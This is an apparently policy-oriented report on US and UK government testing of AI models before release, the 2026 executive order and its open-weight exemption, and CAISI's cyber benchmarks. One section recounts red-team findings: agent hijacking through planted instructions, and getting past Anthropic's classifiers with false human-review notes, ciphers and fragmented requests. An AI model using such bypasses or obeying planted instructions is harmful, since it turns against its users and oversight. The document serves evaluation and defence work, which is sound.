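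The government restricted models in June 2026, but CAISI's tests seem to have had little to do with it. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model only days before export controls took it offline. CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but more senior people made the decision. That month the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quoted a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that limited release was "not our preferred long term model". Both companies had access agreements, but these did not protect them from sudden restrictions.

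Given that record, an open-weight developer that fears intervention may take a bad finding seriously even though it has no duty to. But the government has the most leverage before the model is published, so an official who disliked a result would have to learn of it and act in whatever time the developer had allowed.

### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on 12 September 2025. These accounts remain the most detailed public description of what CAISI's work produces, though both companies were writing about their own successes. NIST endorsed them later that month and credited the British institute as a partner.

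CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, using the agent itself to help find them. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

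In OpenAI's account, the UK AI Security Institute did the biological work. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute unprotected versions of the models, prototypes of the safeguards and the written reasoning of the internal programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by repairing the product, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some filters.

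Anthropic described attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block jailbreaks. Testers got past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, hiding requests in ciphers, and breaking harmful text into harmless-looking fragments. Another jailbreak was so hard to detect that Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard instead of patching it. The company credited the findings to "government red-teamers" as a group, so CAISI's share is unknown.

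### Which fixes an open release could use

Almost all of the reported fixes changed software around the model, and neither company reported removing a dangerous ability from the model itself. Changing the surrounding software may be enough for a closed model, since every user has to go through the filters.

The ChatGPT Agent repair would carry over best to open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model often publishes software for running it as an agent, and could fix a similar flaw in that software before release. An update issued after release might also work, because a hijacked agent harms its user, who therefore has a strong reason to install the fix. People running the software on their own machines would take longer than one business day to install it, and some never would.

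A developer can publish an improved classifier with the weights, and a hospital or a company that hosts the model for customers may want to use it. But anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out, and months of work on defeating ciphers and false review notes would then make no difference.

By the end of the 2025 work, the British institute thought that finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice the attacker and close the account. This is a strong defence for a closed model, but a developer cannot monitor use or ban accounts once people run the model themselves.

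The part of this testing that an open release could use in full is the measurement of the unprotected model. With a closed model, this test shows how much the filters have to block, while with an open model it comes closer to describing the capabilities the developer is about to release, though it can miss skills that others add by retraining. Retraining a model after an alarming result takes longer than patching a filter, so CAISI would need an open model earlier. OpenAI's conclusion that continuing collaboration is worth more than a single test before launch fits closed models better, because a flaw found three months after launch can still be fixed for every user.

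Rob van der Veer, a security specialist whom Goldman quoted, advised people to test models but to "design the system as if the model can still fail". The developer of a closed model designs that system, whereas each person who downloads an open-weight model designs their own or uses the model without one.

### Whether the agreements cover open-weight models

Four of the five signatories publish open-weight models as well as selling closed ones. Google has the Gemma family, Microsoft has the Phi family, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, and xAI has posted the weights of older versions of Grok. Because the texts of the agreements are private, outsiders can only infer from a few public phrases whether they cover these models.

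Some evidence suggests the agreements cover open-weight models. In May 2026 NIST wrote that the agreements enable evaluation of "AI models before they are publicly available", and it made no exception for any release method. The 2024 announcement mentioned access before and after "public release", a phrase that fits posting weights at least as well as launching a paid service. In both cases the agreement is with the company rather than for a named product. Nothing in the public record would prevent OpenAI or Google from giving CAISI an open-weight model.

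The narrower reading is based on the adjectives. The 2024 memoranda covered "major" new models, and the 2026 announcement concerned "frontier" AI and mentioned tests of "state-of-the-art" models. A company could fairly conclude that a small open model well behind its best closed one was neither major nor frontier. It could take the same view of the most capable open model available to download anywhere in the world, which would be the most useful one to test.

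Judging by the public wording, an open-weight model is eligible for testing, but its developer has probably not promised to submit it. The administration's August framework distinguishes between open and closed models, but nobody has disclosed a similar distinction in the access agreements.

A delay between selling access to a model and releasing its weights creates another difficulty. Suppose a company sells access in January, after a CAISI test, and posts the weights in September. By NIST's wording, the test took place before the model was "publicly available", and no public document calls for another test before the weights are released. The January result would still be some evidence of the model's abilities. But testers in January would have had less reason to examine what strangers could do by retraining the model, and a given ability may have become more or less dangerous by September.

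### Britain's place in the testing

Under the 2024 agreements, the American office planned to collaborate closely with its British partner in giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. The two offices also have their own memorandum on sharing research and testing, according to Transformer. The British institute later wrote that the 2025 work showed the value of a partnership between the two countries (AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*).

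In September 2026 the White House interrupted this arrangement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

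Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute earlier that month, limiting the model to a set of American organisations. Two days before the request was reported, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected these three models with the request.

Under such a rule, the two offices could not work on a model together from the beginning, as they did in 2025. Britain would have to wait for the Americans to finish, and would test the model after release unless the company postponed its launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still uncover problems, but comes too late for the developer to change its safeguards before launch. American testing could also suffer, because many of the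 published findings were British. The delay would matter most for an open-weight model, because anyone could have copied it before the second office tested it.

The request seems to have lasted only a few weeks. On 12 October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, cited a Telegraph report that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to Reuters. American developers, including any without a CAISI agreement, may therefore be able to use the British institute again. But the request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic's new closed models, and the reports of its reversal did not mention open weights.

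## The June 2026 order and the exemption of open models

In the summer of 2026 the White House set up a second voluntary way for the government to examine models before release, separate from CAISI's access agreements. President Trump ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, and officials showed the resulting framework to companies on 4 August. Only the order is public. Nearly everything known about the framework, including its exemption for open-weight models, comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

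### What section 3 of the order sets up

According to the Center for American Progress, the order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had strong hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with cybersecurity throughout. Section 3, on frontier models, puts the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and CISA (acting for the Department of Homeland Security) in charge. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a test and a procedure.

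The test is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring models. The agencies are to use it to assess "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The wording clearly lets the NSA's director choose the threshold but is less clear about who judges each model against it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, though a company without cleared staff cannot see the benchmark.

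The procedure is voluntary for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government early access under terms that protect the company's secrets and intellectual property. The company can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model before the public does and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

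The order allows the government up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March and to everybody else on 1 April, the government's access could begin around the end of January, two months before the public's. But the order sets no minimum for the government's early access or the partners', so a developer could take part and still give the government only a few days. Earlier drafts had called for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

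Section 2 helps explain why the partners matter. It creates a clearinghouse through which the government and industry coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order seems designed more to give defenders a head start than to decide whether a model is safe to release, and it provides no procedure for refusing a release.

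Section 3(c) disclaims mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. "Publication" and "distribution" fit the posting of weights well, so the clause protects open-weight developers as much as closed ones. But it limits only section 3, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5, the order creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer that wanted a review and didn't get one could not sue under it.

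### What the order leaves out

NIST has only a consultative role. The three lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, while they design the benchmark and the framework. The order does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about the threshold. It does not name CAISI, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in the new review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

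The benchmark measures cyber ability, and there is no equivalent for biology or chemistry. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a toxin would fall below the threshold. For biological and chemical risks, the access agreements remain the only announced federal route to testing before release. Including open-weight models in the June process would therefore close only part of the gap in pre-release testing.

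The order does not mention open weights. Section 3 bases coverage on a model's cyber capabilities, so a reader in June would reasonably have concluded that sufficiently capable open-weight models were covered too. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and warned of gaps in coverage if the agencies drew the criteria too narrowly. Officials added the exemption in the framework they wrote afterwards, and can presumably remove it the same way, without a new order from the President.

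### What officials confirmed about the August framework

The administration has confirmed little on the record beyond the framework's existence. A White House official told Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that it "was complete by the deadline" and that the administration was discussing next steps with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had commented on a draft. In a letter of 30 October, written for a lawsuit, the government identified the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Neither statement mentions open weights.

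The White House held staff-level meetings with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. The White House declined to comment.

### What unnamed sources said

According to Axios' *Scoop*, people briefed at the meetings said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after their release.

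The sources described a demanding review for closed models. Developers would keep the model in a high-security environment during the 30 days, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. They asked for versions as close as possible to the planned release.

Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, gave a similar account in The Wall Street Journal. Only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability would submit their models for review, and open models from American companies, including Nvidia, would be exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not. Industry executives told the newspaper that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly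 if safety concerns came up later.

A one-sentence Reuters story, *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026), went further, citing two sources who said the administration would not safety-test open-weight models. Read literally, that would include tests by CAISI. The fuller accounts describe an exemption from one framework, which is the safer reading. They do not report that CAISI's agreements with companies that also publish open weights were cancelled.

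The accounts agree closely enough that the exemption itself is not in much doubt. How it works is less certain. The review takes place before release, when the developer has not yet posted any weights, so whether a model is exempt must depend on what its developer says it plans to do. None of the reports explains what happens if the plan changes. If a company sold access to a model and published the weights months later, the framework would apparently cover the first release but not the second.

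It is also unclear whether developers of exempt models can still request a review, and Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights were unsure. If they can't, the framework excludes developers that want the NSA to examine a model before anyone can download it. The order itself does not bar such requests, since any developer may ask the government whether its model is covered.

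Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, had staff at the meetings. The week before, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whose department is one of the three in charge of the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported those meetings in *SCOOP*, an article in the conservative outlet the Daily Signal. None of this coverage establishes that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings produced it.

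### Whether the exemption still stands

Officials qualified the exemption as soon as they disclosed it. Sources told Mitchell that at the 4 August meeting officials described adding open-weight models as "under consideration". Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news-agency summary of the American coverage, also reported that open models might face review later if their abilities advanced sharply. WIRED reported a firmer plan on 12 August. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) summarised WIRED's report the next day, saying that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability.

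By early December, no official appears to have announced that change and no later report appears to have confirmed it, so the exemption is the last known position. Because the document is secret, officials could have amended it and told only the companies concerned.

The framework already excludes models below the frontier, whether open or closed, so the exemption affects only open models strong enough to be covered. If the White House made the reported change and included open models "once they reach" that level, it would eliminate the exemption entirely, and the framework would treat open and closed models alike.

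Officials would still need a way to tell when an open model has reached the frontier. The NSA could download each new American release and run its benchmark, but by then everyone else could download the model too. To catch the first dangerous open model before its release, officials would need developers to submit models without waiting for proof of frontier ability, even though some might turn out to be harmless.

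### What the freedom-of-information case produced

Within days of the meetings, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The next day CBS News reported that it was still unpublished.

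The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed its own request on 7 August and on 1 September sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the group wanted the text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for the review.

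The government sent 132 pages in mid-September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", the AI researcher Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy and the government then agreed to narrow the request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

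Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the 30 October letter and its index, which describes each withheld record without disclosing it. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. For the seven-page framework, it claimed exemptions that cover national security, cybersecurity information that companies share with the government, and confidential advice within the executive branch. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework, it pointed to a 24 May draft of the executive order, which it also withheld. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

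The other 28 records, which are secret, are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that name the trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were evidently approving partners before they had finished writing the procedure. It came one day before OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

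The government said it drew the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. A company that sells access to a closed model has such a list and can add to it gradually, but one that posts weights for anyone to download often has no customers in that sense and no gradual release. The review may have left out open models partly because officials designed it around selling access, although the order would also let an open-weight developer share its weights privately with a few hospitals or utilities before publishing them.

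The index does not settle whether the exemption changed. It lists only the 31 July version of the framework, but the narrowed request was for the text that officials had reportedly completed by 1 August, so an amended version might not have matched the request.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

The six companies in the White House accord of 29 September are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. All but Anthropic have published open weights, so the administration could have asked the group for a commitment on open releases.

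The accord describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. The monitoring should cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones, which makes the accord broader than the June order. Mascellino's account mentions neither a government test nor open weights. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

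An external auditor could examine an open-weight model before release, but the reported terms don't require it. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, and a company could pass with sound procedures for measuring danger but no rule for acting on the results. For an open model, any protection the accord offers has to come before the company posts the files.

On 3 December the six companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December each company is to hire auditors, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external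 auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quoted the White House statement at length, and the quoted passages don't mention open weights or government testing. An open-weight model released in December would come out before the minimum standards were due.

The task force might still take up the question. It had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (AFP, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that the task force had begun work, so its report should arrive in late January or February 2027. The title of AFP's story suggests that the task force won't seek to place new burdens on developers.

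### Arguments for leaving open models out

The simplest defence of the exemption is that the review is for the most capable systems, and open-weight models trail the frontier. But the gap may not be large. Fortune described the Chinese open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as "uncomfortably close" to the American frontier. An open model that trails by enough will also fall below the threshold without an exemption.

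The exemption mainly gives weaker developers certainty. Because "state-of-the-art" is undefined and the benchmark is secret, a small company would rather know that it may publish than have to ask the NSA. That preference is reasonable, but officials could provide this certainty by telling companies roughly where the threshold lies, without exempting the strongest open models.

A more political argument is that American open models need help against Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan already commits the government to encouraging open weights, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described the exemption as a possible sign that the administration wants more open models made in the United States. Some observers told Fortune that companies trying to catch up with the leading developers would face fewer obstacles. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in Axios' *What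 Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

A start-up that has never needed a secure facility or detailed access logs would have to pay for both to go through the review, and might also lose a month. Some of these requirements make little sense for a model whose weights will soon be public, because someone who stole them would have them only a few weeks early. Officials could loosen the terms for open releases and still test the models.

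Testing might help American open models compete. PYMNTS reported that the lack of testing had begun to matter to financial firms choosing between suppliers. A bank's security department might well prefer an American model that the government had examined to a Chinese one that it had not. But the government would have to publish something about the results, which it has become reluctant to do.

Others point out that developers in China would not submit their models to a voluntary American review. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, and described restrictions on their use as a separate fight over access and procurement. The administration has considered other tools, including conditions on American firms that host Chinese models, an official advisory against using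 them, and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special trade restrictions.

This explains why the framework would do little about Kimi or Qwen, but not why Nvidia should be exempt. The two issues are connected only through uplift. Delaying an American model protects nobody if an equally capable Chinese one is already available, but officials would need a test to know that the two were equal. It is also unclear whether the exemption helps American firms on balance. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a boost.

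### Arguments for testing them

The main argument against the exemption is that a developer cannot undo an open release. If the government can examine only some models in advance, it should presumably start with the ones nobody can correct afterwards. The framework instead exempts those models and provides for review of the ones whose developers could still fix them after launch.

The order's rationale supports the same conclusion. It gives hospitals and utilities a head start so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same abilities. With an open model, defenders can get that head start only before publication.

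Supporters of open release can argue that it also helps defenders. A utility can run a downloaded model on its own network, without sending a supplier details of its own weaknesses. A few weeks' wait would not remove this benefit. Small organisations are usually slower to repair their systems than attackers are to exploit them, so simultaneous release favours the attackers at first.

The exemption may also reward companies for choosing the form of release that is hardest to control. The developer of a closed model would lock it down for a month and clear its early customers with the government, while the developer of an equally capable open model could post the weights immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have little incentive to switch to open releases, because giving away a leading model would destroy the revenue that pays for the next one. The incentive is larger for companies that earn their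 money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips and benefits when more people run models, and Meta has already moved between open and closed releases. It is hard to judge how much a voluntary review would affect such a decision, but it would push companies towards publishing the weights just as a model became dangerous enough to be covered.

Anthropic has called for testing of both open and closed models. It has a commercial interest in that position, since it sells closed models and would like its open competitors to face the same review, though the argument from irreversibility doesn't depend on who makes it. Other companies have signed a joint letter in favour of open weights. The debate continued into October, when the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

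The best reason for open-weight developers to resist inclusion in the framework may be the experience of OpenAI, a closed developer. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request and then had to wait until 8 July for what Axios called a "green light". An open-weight developer in the same position could not offer a limited preview to paying customers while it waited. It would have a finished model that it felt unable to publish, under a framework it might not be allowed to read.

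The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It would apply the same protections to open-weight models, which would give their developers less to fear from a test. The administration is instead asking companies to trust a secret process, and an open-weight developer that can avoid it has little reason to volunteer.

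## How CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical capabilities

CAISI has published more about its cyber testing than its biological or chemical testing. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it published five evaluations that included cyber tests of open-weight models, all from Chinese developers. On biology, it has published two joint reports from 2024, both on closed models, and one small benchmark result from 2026. Its only public work on chemical risk since it took its present form appears to be a set of chemistry questions that a private company built with it.

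### Kinds of test

The easiest test to run is a set of questions with known answers. Testers give a model several hundred questions, and a program or a second model grades the answers. The score is the percentage the model gets right. CAISI uses GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that most people other than specialists get wrong. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions about a laboratory technique is different from carrying it out. NIST treats this as a problem of construct validity, which means whether a test measures what its users claim it measures.

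Question sets also become less useful over time. In biology, many cover "dual-use" knowledge, which serves both medicine and weapons. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues found that many of the tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think bear on real-world risk, so the average score for a whole set can look flat even as models improve on those tasks. Models can also learn a public test's contents during training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, told FedScoop that governments need tests no model has seen before (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

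Hands-on tasks give the model a goal and some tools, such as a command line. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common exercise in security training, the goal is a hidden piece of text that the model can read only by breaking into a program. A computer can mark the attempt, because the model either finds the text or doesn't. The same model can score higher if testers let it keep trying for longer or give it a better harness, the software that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a computer science doctoral student at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in this surrounding software.

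A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can carry out many such steps in sequence. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses one called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows only that a model could attack a small, badly protected network. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may stop when it can't manage one technical step or when it loses track of a long plan. UK AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks.

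Expert probing, often called red-teaming, lets specialists improvise. CAISI worked this way in 2025 when it combined several weaknesses to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent. Experts can find things that nobody thought to write a question about. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and how much time they have, so two models are hard to compare this way, and finding nothing may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

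Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what officials care about, which is how much a model would help an attacker. Researchers let some volunteers use the model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. They can't ask anyone to make a real pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes, and they have to guess how well their volunteers resemble real attackers. These studies are slow, and a newer model may be released before one ends. NIST's draft guide to uplift evaluations is still open for comment, so its recommendations are not final.

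Cyber is the easiest of the three domains to test because both the test and the harm happen on computers. A model can find a flaw, write the attack code and run it, and the attack either works or fails. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that harm in biology requires somebody to acquire materials, get access to equipment and carry out protocols. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, therefore expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, without one clear line. Even a correct answer to a biology question can be of little use to a beginner.

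### CAISI's first tests of Chinese open models

CAISI published its first evaluation of this kind on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek had already published the weights of all three of its models. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model.

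CAISI also reported individual cyber scores in its next evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot AI released the model's weights on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 12 December. CAISI used two public benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit known flaws in real software, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 36.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 65.6%. On Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges from competitions, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40.0%, and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

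The table of results has no error ranges, so a reader can't tell whether the smaller gaps between models are real. The two benchmarks also rank some models differently. Anthropic's Opus 4 was narrowly ahead of GPT-5 on CVE-Bench but far behind on Cybench. A single cyber score can therefore depend a good deal on which kind of hacking the benchmark tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and a common scale

By spring 2026 CAISI had replaced both benchmarks with a harder one. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April and reported on 1 May, CAISI (2026) used CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges selected from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. It ran the downloaded weights on rented cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. The model worked in a standard harness called ReAct, in which it reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. CAISI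 limited it to a million "weighted tokens" per challenge. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the weighting counts each token written as one and each token read as much less.

V4 Pro scored 32%, level with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the challenges and estimated its score on the full set statistically, so the match with GPT-5.4 mini is only approximate.

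The estimate came from item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who take different exams. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a points scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task.

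On that scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro solves it half the time. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46, so it could be as capable as V4 Pro. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

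The overall score weights five domains equally, and only one of them is cyber. The method also gives each model a single ability score, so it describes a generalist model better than a specialized one. An open model trained intensively for hacking could be much more dangerous than its overall score suggests.

### GLM-5.2, the fullest report

The most detailed account of CAISI's methods is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which measures cyber ability on a separate scale so that software or mathematics scores can't distort it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and that its cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

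CAISI downloaded the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It checked its setup by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published.

GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points. In the same report, Opus 4.8 solved 48.4% (standard error 3.0), Anthropic's Mythos Preview 65.6% (2.8) and GPT-5.5 70.5% (2.7). The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 34% to 45% for GLM-5.2 and from 42% to 54% for Opus 4.8. These overlap slightly, but a more careful test of the difference narrowly favours Opus 4.8.

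CAISI deliberately gave the American models an advantage in the capability tests by using versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their external filters. All the models kept their trained refusals, and CAISI didn't test any copies with those refusals removed.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's trained refusals with 30 requests for help with plainly malicious hacking. The model refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that did not state a malicious purpose, and a person planning an attack would naturally leave that purpose out.

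### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

The next evaluation was the first in this series to be published before the model's weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two institutes don't mention receiving the weights, so they presumably used a hosted service, and they explain that the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Because Moonshot released the model before its weights, the governments could partly test it a few days before anyone could copy it, apparently without any agreement with Moonshot.

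On "The Last Ones", one of the assessment's two tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had finished in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It still shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, and an attacker can try again after a failure. UK AISI estimated that one full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46.

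| Model | CAISI's report | Weights already public? | Model's cyber scores | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes | CVE-Bench 36.7%, Cybench 40.0% | GPT-5: 65.6%, 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Yes | CVE-Bench 50.5%, Cybench 40.0% | GPT-5: 65.6%, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | CTF-Archive-Diamond 32% (part estimated) | GPT-5.5: 71% |
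| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | CTF-Archive-Diamond 39.3% ± 2.9, ExploitBench 21.4% ± 0.9 | GPT-5.5: 70.5% ± 2.7, 40.7% ± 1.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | No, due by 27 July | ExploitBench 32.2% | Leading models: 76.2% |

The "±" figures are standard errors, and the table leaves them out where CAISI did not print them.

### What 32% on ExploitBench means

The second test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a copy of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw in it, along with the patch that fixed the flaw. The model has to build an attack on the flaw but doesn't have to discover it. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and checks 16 milestones, called "flags", for each one. The flags start with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program and end with arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. In its GLM-5.2 report,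 CAISI gave the percentage of all the flags that a model captured.

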